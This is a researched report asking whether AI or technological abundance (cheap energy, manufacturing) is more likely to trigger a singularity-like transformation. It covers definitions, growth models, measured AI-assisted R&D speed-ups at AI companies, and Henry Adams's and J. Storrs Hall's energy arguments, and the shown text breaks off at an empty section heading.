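# Whether AI or technological abundance is more likely to trigger a singularity-like transformation of society

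## What would count as a singularity, and as its trigger

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which technology changes society so quickly that past experience is no longer much of a guide. Most people who write about it today have artificial intelligence in mind. But people have had similar hopes for other technologies for at least as long, such as reactors that would make electricity almost free and factories that could build nearly anything, including more factories. If society does change beyond recognition within a few years, the question is whether the first cause will be AI or energy and goods that have become nearly free.

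Anyone asking whether AI or technological abundance is more likely to trigger a singularity first has to decide what would count as a singularity and as its cause. It is easy to choose definitions that settle the question in advance, as the best-known one does.

### What people mean by the word

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a mathematician who pioneered the modern computer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam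 describes the conversation in one sentence, without dating it, making clear which of them chose the word, or mentioning thinking machines.

Von Neumann's magazine essay *Can we survive technology?* (1955) described the industrial revolution as a supply of cheaper energy, easier controls and faster communications, each of which made the other two more effective. He predicted that within a few decades energy might be "free – just like the unmetered air". He expected free energy, greater automation, better communications and control of the climate to strain the world's political order. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated reprint of the essay, remarks that free energy still seemed to be in the distant future more than sixty years later. If Ulam's sentence reflects the same worries as the essay, the original idea of a singularity had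 at least as much to do with abundance as with AI.

The AI version has a separate origin in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The statistician I. J. Good argued there that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI does the work of improving AI. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

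The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that von Neumann, in the Ulam passage, appeared to be thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman minds. Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

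This definition settles the question in AI's favor, because material abundance alone does not count as a singularity. If every household had free electricity and a machine that could build a car overnight, Vinge would still say that no singularity had happened, however strange life had become. He described a future without a singularity, in which computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the work of designing it, nothing ever "wakes up", and people remember the period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

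Strictly speaking, the trigger by definition is superhuman intelligence, which is a little broader than AI. Vinge listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large computer networks that together with their users become a superhuman intelligence, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The last needs no AI, though the first three depend on better computer hardware.

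The phrase "never properly absorbed" amounts to a claim that people cannot turn sudden plenty into a new kind of society without the help of greater minds. That may well be true, but it needs evidence, which a definition can't provide.

Other writers use the word far more loosely. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings from the literature, ranging from accelerating change to a rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time. One of the nine is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people expect the word to mean. Some versions stress AI and others cover technological change in general. Under the broader versions, a revolution in nanotechnology would qualify even without superhuman intelligence.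 An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussion of AI safety research, reports a shorter list by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky of three schools: accelerating change (which he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil), a horizon past which prediction fails (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good).

People could agree on every fact about 2026 and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun, because they define it differently. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we are now in the singularity", while also describing the transition as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. A follower of Kurzweil could accept that. A follower of Vinge would first want evidence of a superhuman mind, and an economist would want to see the growth figures.

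A singularity is best defined by its effect, with its cause left open. Kurzweil's 2005 definition, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, comes close to this by describing a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and counts the arrivals of farming and industry as earlier examples.

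In this report, a *singularity-like transformation* is a change in society as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution and much faster, whatever its cause. The definition includes such a change brought about by cheap fusion power, and excludes a superhuman mind that has no effect outside its laboratory.

### How to measure a break

"As large as the industrial revolution" is still vague, and the usual way to make it more precise is to look at economic growth. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles its output in about 23 years. This doubling time falls to a little over 7 years at 10% growth and to one year at 100%. Over ten years, 3% growth adds about a third to output, while 100% growth multiplies it by 1,024.

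*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the AI blog Second Thoughts, describes a scenario that shows how much a shorter doubling time can speed up growth. Ten thousand advanced robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and set up mines and factories. They build enough robots to double their number each year, so by 2065 there are about 10 million, a thousand times as many as at the start. Better materials and fusion power then cut the doubling time to six months, and over the next ten years the number grows another millionfold, to ten trillion in 2075.

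A break in growth means that the doubling time itself gets shorter, so fast growth alone doesn't count. An economy that keeps doubling every 23 years is growing exponentially, but nothing special happens at any point on its curve. In a break, the doubling time might keep shrinking, or it might drop in one step from an old steady value to a new one. Hanson reads the past in the second way, with world output doubling about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years now.

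Sandberg gives an equation that separates the cases. Let X be the amount of knowledge (output would do as well), and let it grow at the speed

dX/dt = g · X^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ says how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, and growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, growth continues but the percentage rate falls as the stock builds up. If φ is above 1, the percentage rate rises with the stock, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

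If φ = 2 and growth begins at 3% a year, the first doubling takes about 17 years, instead of the 23 it would take at a constant 3%. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into about 33 years. This is a singularity in the literal, mathematical sense, and it has given critics an easy reason to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Sandberg thinks they are wrong to do so, and notes that few people, if any, believe in infinite progress. A formula that blows up in 33 years can still describe the first 25 quite well. The infinity means that the formula must stop applying before year 33 and that some other pattern will take over. He also points out that economists tend to choose equations for knowledge that rule out explosive growth from the start, which settles the question by definition.

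Growth figures are a rough measure of social transformation. A disaster that killed most of humanity would transform society, while growth figures showed a collapse in output. Output could also multiply while families, governments and churches carried on much as before.

The requirement that the change be *much faster* than earlier revolutions is harder to meet than it looks. Von Neumann observed that faster machines had mostly not made things happen sooner. Because human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, people had used the extra speed to operate on a larger scale in the same amount of time. Firms and states grew, and economic activity covered larger areas. If he was right, anyone who proposes a cause for a singularity-like transformation has to explain how society could change faster than human reaction times and habits allow. Thinking machines are an obvious way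 to do this. Free electricity alone is not, though factories that ran without people might be.

### Trigger, condition and result

When someone drops a match in a dry forest and the forest burns, people say the match started the fire. The fire needed oxygen just as much, but the oxygen was already there. The match is the trigger, the oxygen is a necessary condition, and the heat and ash are results.

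The same ingredient can be the trigger of one fire and a condition of another. If a red-hot wire and dry paper are in an airless chamber and someone opens a valve to let air in, the oxygen is the trigger and the hot wire is a condition. The trigger is whichever ingredient arrives last, so its arrival is the first event of the fire.

The same goes for AI and abundance. If electricity became almost free but life changed only modestly for twenty years, until capable AI arrived and the economy took off, AI would be the trigger and cheap energy at most a condition. If capable AI instead spent twenty years short of electricity, and the economy took off when somebody built a cheap fusion reactor, the reactor would be the trigger. Both histories contain the same two technologies and may end in the same place.

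A result can also be mistaken for a trigger because it can keep the process going, as the heat of a burning tree dries out the next one. AI could make goods very cheap, and the cheap goods could then cause most of the visible changes in how people live. Abundance would still be a result rather than the trigger, even if people who lived through it remembered the free housing and hardly thought about the software.

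The trigger is harder to identify if an AI system designs a fusion reactor but society changes little until the reactors are running. If the same reactor would have had the same effect had humans designed it, cheap energy was the trigger and AI was just one way of inventing it. If the transformation also needed AI to run the factories and do the research, the trigger was AI, or the two together. Nobody can rerun history to check, so arguments about triggers always depend on some theory of what would have happened otherwise.

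There may also be no single trigger. Von Neumann described the industrial revolution as having three strands that strengthened one another. In a passage that Fabius Maximus reprints, he wrote that the decisive novelty in James Watt's steam engine was its automatic valve control, including the "governor" that regulated its speed. He emphasized the machine's ability to control itself, whereas most people would cite the steam engine as the classic case of cheap energy changing the world.

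### Three kinds of abundance

"Abundance" covers several different things, and they don't have to arrive together.

*Energy abundance* means usable energy so cheap and plentiful that it no longer limits what people make or do. Von Neumann's unmetered electricity is the standard example.

*Manufacturing abundance* is the ability to make almost any physical product at a cost near that of its raw materials and energy. The most ambitious version is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), a proposed technology in which tiny machines build products by placing molecules in exact positions. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the case for APM in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, in which he envisioned factories small enough to fit on a desktop or in a garage.

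*Resource abundance* is a very large increase in available land, minerals or other materials, including those from space.

Energy, materials and manufacturing capacity can each become abundant while the others stay scarce. Free electricity, for example, does not create copper. Even a perfect factory uses materials and power that cost money, so abundant manufacturing makes goods only as cheap as energy and resources allow.

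Many writers treat technological abundance as something that follows AI. Three years before his better-known paper, Good (1962) described a sequence in which thinking machines come first, then design efficient low-grade robots that put people out of work. The future described in the Second Thoughts post depends on AI, robots, and advances in materials and manufacturing, with AI expected to speed up the other two. The Foresight Institute has a long-standing interest in nanotechnology, yet its undated post *Nanotech and AI* puts real AI about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that. The post presents this as a futurist's intuition, and it concerns only timing, not whether AI would cause the advances in nanotechnology.

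A minority holds that abundance could come first and trigger the singularity. One reader, commenting on the Ceres scenario, argues that the robots on the asteroid may not need human-level intelligence. They need to build new robots efficiently, find the materials, and correct their own errors without human help, and machines that could never hold a conversation or prove a theorem might be able to do all of that. If the reader is right, Ceres could fill up with robots before anything there was able to think, and the ten trillion digital scientists in the original story would be a result of the boom rather than its cause.

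## The case for AI as the trigger

The case for AI as the trigger is that AI would let companies build researchers and workers much as they now build trucks. Economies still depend on people to invent new products and methods and to make and deliver things, because machines have never fully taken over either job. The supply of people grows slowly, whatever anyone is willing to pay, so a government that can order ten thousand trucks for next year can't do the same for experienced engineers.

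People often confuse two arguments for AI as the trigger, though either could be right even if the other is wrong. The first is that AI would speed up technological progress by taking over research. The second is that AI would take over ordinary work, which would let the workforce grow as fast as factories can make chips and machines, even without new inventions.

### AI that does research

The best-known version of the research argument is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, however, and if the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, progress will slow down instead of accelerating.

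Economists have an equation for this contest. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models of advanced AI and use a version that, in slightly different symbols, looks like this:

g = c · L^λ / T^β

Here T is the level of technology, g is the rate at which it grows, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

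While the researchers are human, steady technological growth needs ever more of them, because β pushes growth toward zero if L stays fixed as T rises. The long-run growth rate of technology is λ/β times the population growth rate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third for the economy as a whole. A population growing at 1% a year would then support technological growth of only about a third of a percent a year.

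Now let computers do the research. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more computers, so research effort rises in proportion to T. With a constant human population, the equation becomes

g = c · T^(λ−β)

and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, each advance adds more research than difficulty and growth accelerates. This is Sandberg's equation again, with his exponent φ equal to 1 + λ − β. If λ is smaller than β, growth fades out even though the researchers are now machines.

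Suppose λ is 0.5 and technology takes ten years to double the first time. With Bloom's ratio of one third, the second doubling takes 20 years and the third takes 40. If the ratio were 5, the second doubling would take about 7.6 years and the third about 5.7, and the formula would reach infinity after about 41 years. Whether the equation gives stagnation or a singularity depends on this ratio, which nobody has measured for automated research.

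Trammell and Korinek conclude that, at a value of one third, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth without a growing population. With a growing population, it would raise long-run technological growth only modestly, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

But a process that eventually fades can still begin with a large burst. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, and spending on information-processing equipment is still under 2% of US output, so there is room for a lot more. A burst on that scale might also produce the machines that automate everything else, and then it would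 matter little that research alone would have slowed down later.

λ/β may also be higher for AI than for people. The average ability of researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a company can copy its best AI model as often as it likes. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that corrects for this decline and raises the ratio to about three fifths. They also point out that human researchers have to communicate slowly between separate brains, while a company could build one larger AI system instead of many small ones.

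The ratio looks even higher in the fields that matter most for AI. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, which implies a ratio of about 5. In software, the computing power needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year, so efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which puts the ratio above 1, the threshold for explosive growth.

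These sector estimates are probably too generous. They credit chip and software researchers with progress that may have come from other industries, or from more computing power for experiments. Research may also need information that only a growing economy can generate, such as records of how people do their jobs, so even a million brilliant AI researchers could run short of things to learn from. Some economists doubt the equation itself, because extra researchers stop helping beyond a certain point if experiments have to happen one after another. Others think the limit is commercial. If new inventions made old ones obsolete within weeks, nobody would earn enough from an invention to pay for developing it.

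### Evidence from inside the AI companies

AI companies already use AI to do AI research, so they offer an early test. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

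Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many test results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

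Some acceleration seems likely, but the doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than they would like.

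In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up far higher, at up to 12 times. Even a large gain for each person would be consistent with a modest gain for the company. In a July note, METR (2026) explains why with the example of programmers who produce eight times as much code with AI. If coding used to take half of their time, their overall gain under a standard formula is the square root of eight, or about 2.8, because the rest of the job has not sped up. If AI helps mostly with low-stakes code, the gain is between 2.3 and 2.7, and if AI code is wordier than human code, it is lower still.

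Making researchers faster does not speed up AI progress by the same amount either, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. The best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. In the ideas equation, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.4.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none of it.

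The method is a bit circular because Claude models helped assess Claude's own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. A lenient grader would probably inflate the figures for both months, so the increase between them is more informative than either figure alone.

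The evidence from Google DeepMind points to a smaller effect or none. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need human editing. An internal index of 92 tests has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, up from 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% is not statistically significant. Google attributed Argon's own above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

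Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed at the end of November, when he credited the company's faster pace to advances in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. An executive's remark to a newspaper is weaker evidence than a measured index. But Google had released at least one more model since the October report, so both statements could be accurate.

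The two companies' results are also closer than the headlines suggest. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times, which is about the same as Google's statistically insignificant increase.

None of these figures shows whether λ is larger than β. In an intelligence explosion, a company's pace would double again, and sooner, rather than doubling once and staying there. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project. One year of faster progress can't support much extrapolation, though it is what the early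 part of an explosion would look like.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI is unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion, in which its intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it surpasses that of humans by orders of magnitude. This would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which Thorstad considers an extraordinary claim. He thinks its supporters have not offered strong enough evidence for it.

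One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. This is true, but the ideas equation already includes it as β, and growth can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. Semiconductors are the standard example, because the industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. But Trammell and Korinek think the same history suggests that automated chip research could be explosive, since efficiency grew so much faster than the workforce. A skeptic has to show that the ratio of λ to β is below 1 in the fields that improve AI, and the estimate of one third is for the whole economy.

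Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. Engineers can't shrink the parts of a chip below the size of atoms, and computing uses energy. Limits like these guarantee that an explosion ends, but society could change beyond recognition long before then. Software, at least, seems to have plenty of room to improve. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the human brain may need about ten thousand times less data than current AI to learn comparable skills. If AI's data needs keep halving every year, closing that gap would take about 13 years even without acceleration.

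A subtler objection is that adding computing power yields less and less additional intelligence. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in playing strength. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Nobody has a natural unit for general intelligence, so it is hard to say whether its growth is linear or exponential. This is a problem for Thorstad, and equally for anyone who predicts intelligence "orders of magnitude" above the human level. Research output is a better subject for the debate because people can at least try to count it.

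His strongest objection is about bottlenecks. Improving an AI system takes many steps, and if only some of them speed up, the others limit the overall pace. The evidence from Anthropic fits this rather well. Staff report working up to 12 times as fast, while the company's models improve about twice as fast. The usual reply is that AI will learn to do the slow steps too, but some of them may not be intellectual work. A cleverer researcher, for example, can make better use of a training run but can't shorten it.

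A singularity-like transformation doesn't require decades of accelerating growth in intelligence, though Thorstad may well be right that the burden of proof lies with people who predict such growth. World economic growth has already accelerated greatly once, during the Industrial Revolution, without an explosion in intelligence. AI that never became much smarter than people could still transform society if it could do their jobs cheaply enough.

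### AI that does the work

In a standard economic model, an economy produces output Y from capital K (buildings, machines and computers) and labor L. Doubling both doubles output, since the economy can build a second copy of every factory and staff it with a second set of workers. Doubling capital alone raises output by less, because the same workers must look after twice as many machines. Each further round of investment adds less output than the one before, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to their number, so a country can't keep getting richer indefinitely just by saving.

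Now suppose that factories can manufacture labor. A robot is a piece of capital, and so is a computer running an AI that does office work. When the economy doubles its capital, it doubles its workforce too, and output doubles. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = A · K

where A is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. Economists call this the AK model. If the economy saves and invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, then

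yearly change in K = s·A·K − d·K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital. Because output is proportional to capital, it is also the growth rate of output:

growth = s·A − d

The returns to investment no longer diminish, so the economy can grow at this rate without new inventions for as long as it has the land, energy and materials.

How fast a fully automated economy grows depends on how much of its output it saves. Suppose it produces one unit of output a year for every three units of capital, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. If it saves 25% of its output, it grows by 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year. That is about as fast as an ordinary economy grows today, even though machines do all the work. If it saves 80%, it grows by about 22% a year and doubles in about three and a half years.

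Automation alone therefore does not produce fast growth, because people also have to reinvest most of the output in more machines. Automation makes this worth doing, whereas an ordinary economy that saved 80% of its output would soon have far more machines than its workers could use.

People might not save so much. Trammell and Korinek note that automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it, but that higher interest rates could either raise or lower saving. Households getting much richer every year might prefer to spend the gains, but a government determined to grow the economy, or firms racing each other, might reinvest nearly everything.

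The other way to grow faster is to raise A. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, so robots that quickly build more robots would raise it directly. Ordinary technical progress would raise it more slowly. If A improved by 2% a year and saving stayed at 25%, growth would rise from 3.3% to about 12% after 35 years and 28% after 70. In this model, an automated economy eventually reaches explosive growth without saving a larger share of its income, but this can take a lifetime.

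If growth takes off this way, AI is the trigger and abundance is the result, because goods become cheap when the labor needed to make them becomes cheap.

### Automating production against automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production leads to fast growth more reliably than automating research does. Once machines can replace workers throughout production, growth rises dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, unless people save very little or machines take very long to reproduce themselves. These exceptions matter because the saving rate in the 3.3% example is 25%, which is quite normal. Automating research alone can raise growth less than automating production does, or far more, depending on λ and β.

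The two reinforce each other if both happen. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital both produces more goods and does more research. Let α stand for how strongly output responds to capital, so that α is about a third today and reaches 1 in the AK model. If research is fully automated, growth accelerates whenever

λ/β > 1 − α

With today's α, the ratio would have to exceed two thirds, but Bloom's estimate is one third. If automation raised α above two thirds, a ratio of one third would be enough. If production were fully automated, growth would accelerate no matter how steeply the difficulty of research rose.

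Natural resources would keep α a little below 1, because nobody can manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income at under 5%, so α could still rise to about 0.95. They accept that resources could become a tighter limit later, but expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a similar model and reach almost the same threshold, 0.68. They define explosive growth as world output rising in a single year to more than 130% of its previous peak. By that standard, the economy in the AK example could never grow explosively without better machines, because it would grow by only 28% even if it saved all of its output.

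Erdil and Besiroglu get growth above 30% a year with a saving rate of only 20% and no technological progress. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000, whereas the United States has over $400,000 of capital for each member of its workforce. If labor is that cheap to make, a unit of capital produces about one and a half units of output a year, compared with a third of a unit in the earlier example.

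The $15,000 price may be too low, because it covers computing but not a body. Chips alone might do an accountant's work, but they can't lift a box. The formula is also sensitive to the price. At $50,000 per worker, 30% growth requires a saving rate of about 46%, and at $150,000 the economy would have to save everything it produced. The argument is strong if most valuable work is mental, and much weaker if the economy also needs millions of expensive robots.

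Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and find none of them decisive. They take regulation seriously, since governments could limit the development or use of AI. But they doubt that governments could maintain such limits for long, because that would take lasting global cooperation while the rewards for defecting were large and the cost of training AI kept falling. They give less weight to the objection that people will insist on goods and services from other humans, which they think may underestimate an AI that could do almost any job.

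Their main complaint is that many critics say land, energy or some task that resists automation will hold back growth, but rarely say at what level of output. The complaint is fair, because such a constraint would prevent a transformation if it stopped growth at twice today's output, but not at a hundred times today's output.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. They also cite the researcher Tom Davidson, who in 2021 tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, assuming someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

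## The case for abundant energy as the trigger

Sixty years before Good wrote about an intelligence explosion, the American historian Henry Adams expected explosive growth in energy. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he observed that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years since 1840. He concluded that, at that rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth.

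Later writers have focused on uranium or sunlight instead of coal, but their reasoning is much the same. Everything people make or do takes energy, and in the past, large increases in energy use came with large changes in how people lived, so a big enough supply of cheap energy should bring another such change.

### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal

Adams chose coal because people in the nineteenth century already measured their progress by it. He counted the useful power coal produced rather than its tonnage, and estimated that a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. If power doubled every ten years, it would grow 64-fold over those sixty years, but this would require only 16 to 21 times as much coal.

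To check the rate, he took an ocean steamer of 1905 with 30,000 horsepower and halved the figure every ten years, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought this was accurate enough, but the check is weak because he named no ship of 1835 for comparison. He had no figures for the eighteenth century. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years and said the exact period mattered little.

Doubling every ten years is steady growth of about 7% a year, and a break from that trend requires the doubling time to shrink. Adams's only evidence that it had shrunk was his guess about the eighteenth century. But he fairly answered people who expected growth to level off soon by pointing out that scientists had expected the same for fifty years and had been wrong. He thought that one more generation at this pace would require "a new social mind".

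Five years later he tried to calculate the date. *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) borrows from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances change between forms such as ice, water and steam. Hatch explains in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that Adams took this to mean that phases change suddenly, with no state in between. Adams assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He dated the "mechanical" phase from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years, so the electric phase would last about 17 years, until 1917. A final "ethereal" phase would last about four, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the end would come in about 2025.

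The square root of a period depends on the unit of time. A period of 300 years gives about 17 years when measured in years, five years when measured in months (the square root of 3,600 is 60), and 173 years when measured in centuries. The resulting dates are therefore meaningless, but a series of ever-shorter phases converging on a definite moment is still recognizably a singularity.

Adams was unsure what would follow. History might come to a long standstill, or thought might reduce the forces of the atom to "costless servitude", with consequences as surprising as the change of water into vapor. In the second case, free energy results from human thought, so Adams's later view is arguably closer to Good's than to his own earlier argument from the coal curve.

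Doubling every ten years would have multiplied power by 1,024 over the twentieth century. Energy use per American rose only about threefold between 1800 and the 1970s and has fallen a little since, according to *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022), a blog post that replots the historical data. The US population grew less than fourfold in the twentieth century, so the country's total energy use grew roughly tenfold. Adams was counting useful power, so better engines narrow the gap, but it remains large. Helen Thompson points out in Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* that Adams mistook the electric dynamo for a new force, when it mostly carried the energy of coal from one place to another. He also overlooked oil.

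### Hall's missing flying cars

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked on nanotechnology, revived the idea more than a century later. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he asks why so little of the future that people expected in the 1960s has arrived. He answers that they expected energy use to keep growing, but it stopped.

He named the old trend the Henry Adams curve. On his account, the usable energy available to civilization grew by about 7% a year for some 300 years, starting with the first steam engines. He attributed three percentage points of this to population growth, two to better efficiency and two to greater energy use per person. In the 1970s, energy use per person in the United States leveled off at around 10 kilowatts, about a hundred times the energy a person gets from food. Progress in physical technology then slowed too. Airliners, for example, are no faster than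 they were in 1970. Computing advanced quickly because it needed little power, and it drew in money and talent that might otherwise have gone into bigger machines.

Hall's most interesting evidence comes from old predictions. In *Why Doesn’t Our Technology Live Up to Our Science Fiction?*, he told the podcast host Jeff Schechtman that predictions from the 1950s and 1960s generally came true if they needed less than about 10 kilowatts per person, and failed if they needed much more. But machines that use a lot of energy tend to be difficult and dangerous for other reasons as well. *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a skeptical review by Seliger (2020), suggests that the best explanation for the lack of flying cars is that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong. If such machines failed for reasons other than a lack of energy, energy use would have leveled off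 because people weren't using them, and Hall would have found the same pattern.

Hall argues that energy growth stopped because the culture came to regard using energy as a sin. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarizes his argument as saying that "green fundamentalism" led to excessive regulation, which kept the country from switching to nuclear power. This flattened energy use, and that caused the stagnation. The reviewer liked the book but found this political analysis its weakest part.

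Hall's claim that each American got 2% more energy every year from George Washington to Jimmy Carter also doesn't match the historical figures. That rate would produce a 43-fold increase over 190 years. Since the peak was 12 kilowatts per person in 1979, Americans in Washington's time would have had 0.28 kilowatts each, less than three times what people get from food. The actual figure was about 4 kilowatts. According to *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph*, Hall's curve appears to fit because he added a constant 2.5 kilowatts to a 2% growth curve and cut off the bottom of the chart, so that the result looks like pure exponential growth.

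Hall's defense is that firewood, the country's main fuel until the 1880s, shouldn't count. He has a point, since a log fire doesn't turn machinery. But without wood, energy use started from almost nothing, and growth from such a small base can be fast for a while. With all fuels included, the real rise averaged 1.4% a year and lasted only from 1897 to 1973, so its end needs less explanation than the end of a 300-year trend would.

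Supporters of the curve have sometimes overstated its growth rate. In Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, Robin Hanson agrees with Hall and says that Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy per person if the trend had continued. Fifty years of 7% growth does give a factor of about 30, but the 7% includes growth in population and efficiency. At 2% growth per person, each American would use 2.7 times as much energy. Works in Progress' *Making energy too cheap to meter* also gave 7% as the growth rate per person at first, but later corrected it to 2%.

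Even if Hall is right about everything, and the right policies could put the country back on the curve, energy per person would double only every 35 years. This might be wonderful, but it would be a return to an old growth mode, far too slow for a singularity-like transformation.

For something faster, Hall looks to a "Second Atomic Age". Uranium costs about as much to dig up as coal and yields a million times the energy, so fuel would no longer be a limit. But he says that nuclear power needs atomically precise manufacturing to make use of it, just as the steam engine needed precision machining. He argues that Thomas Newcomen's 1712 steam engine would have remained a house-sized pump without a century of better machining, and that machining without steam would have produced only bicycles. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, an enthusiastic review, lists AI as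 a third ingredient of the new age. So even the leading advocate of abundant energy doesn't expect it to transform the world by itself.

### Which came first, flat energy or slow growth?

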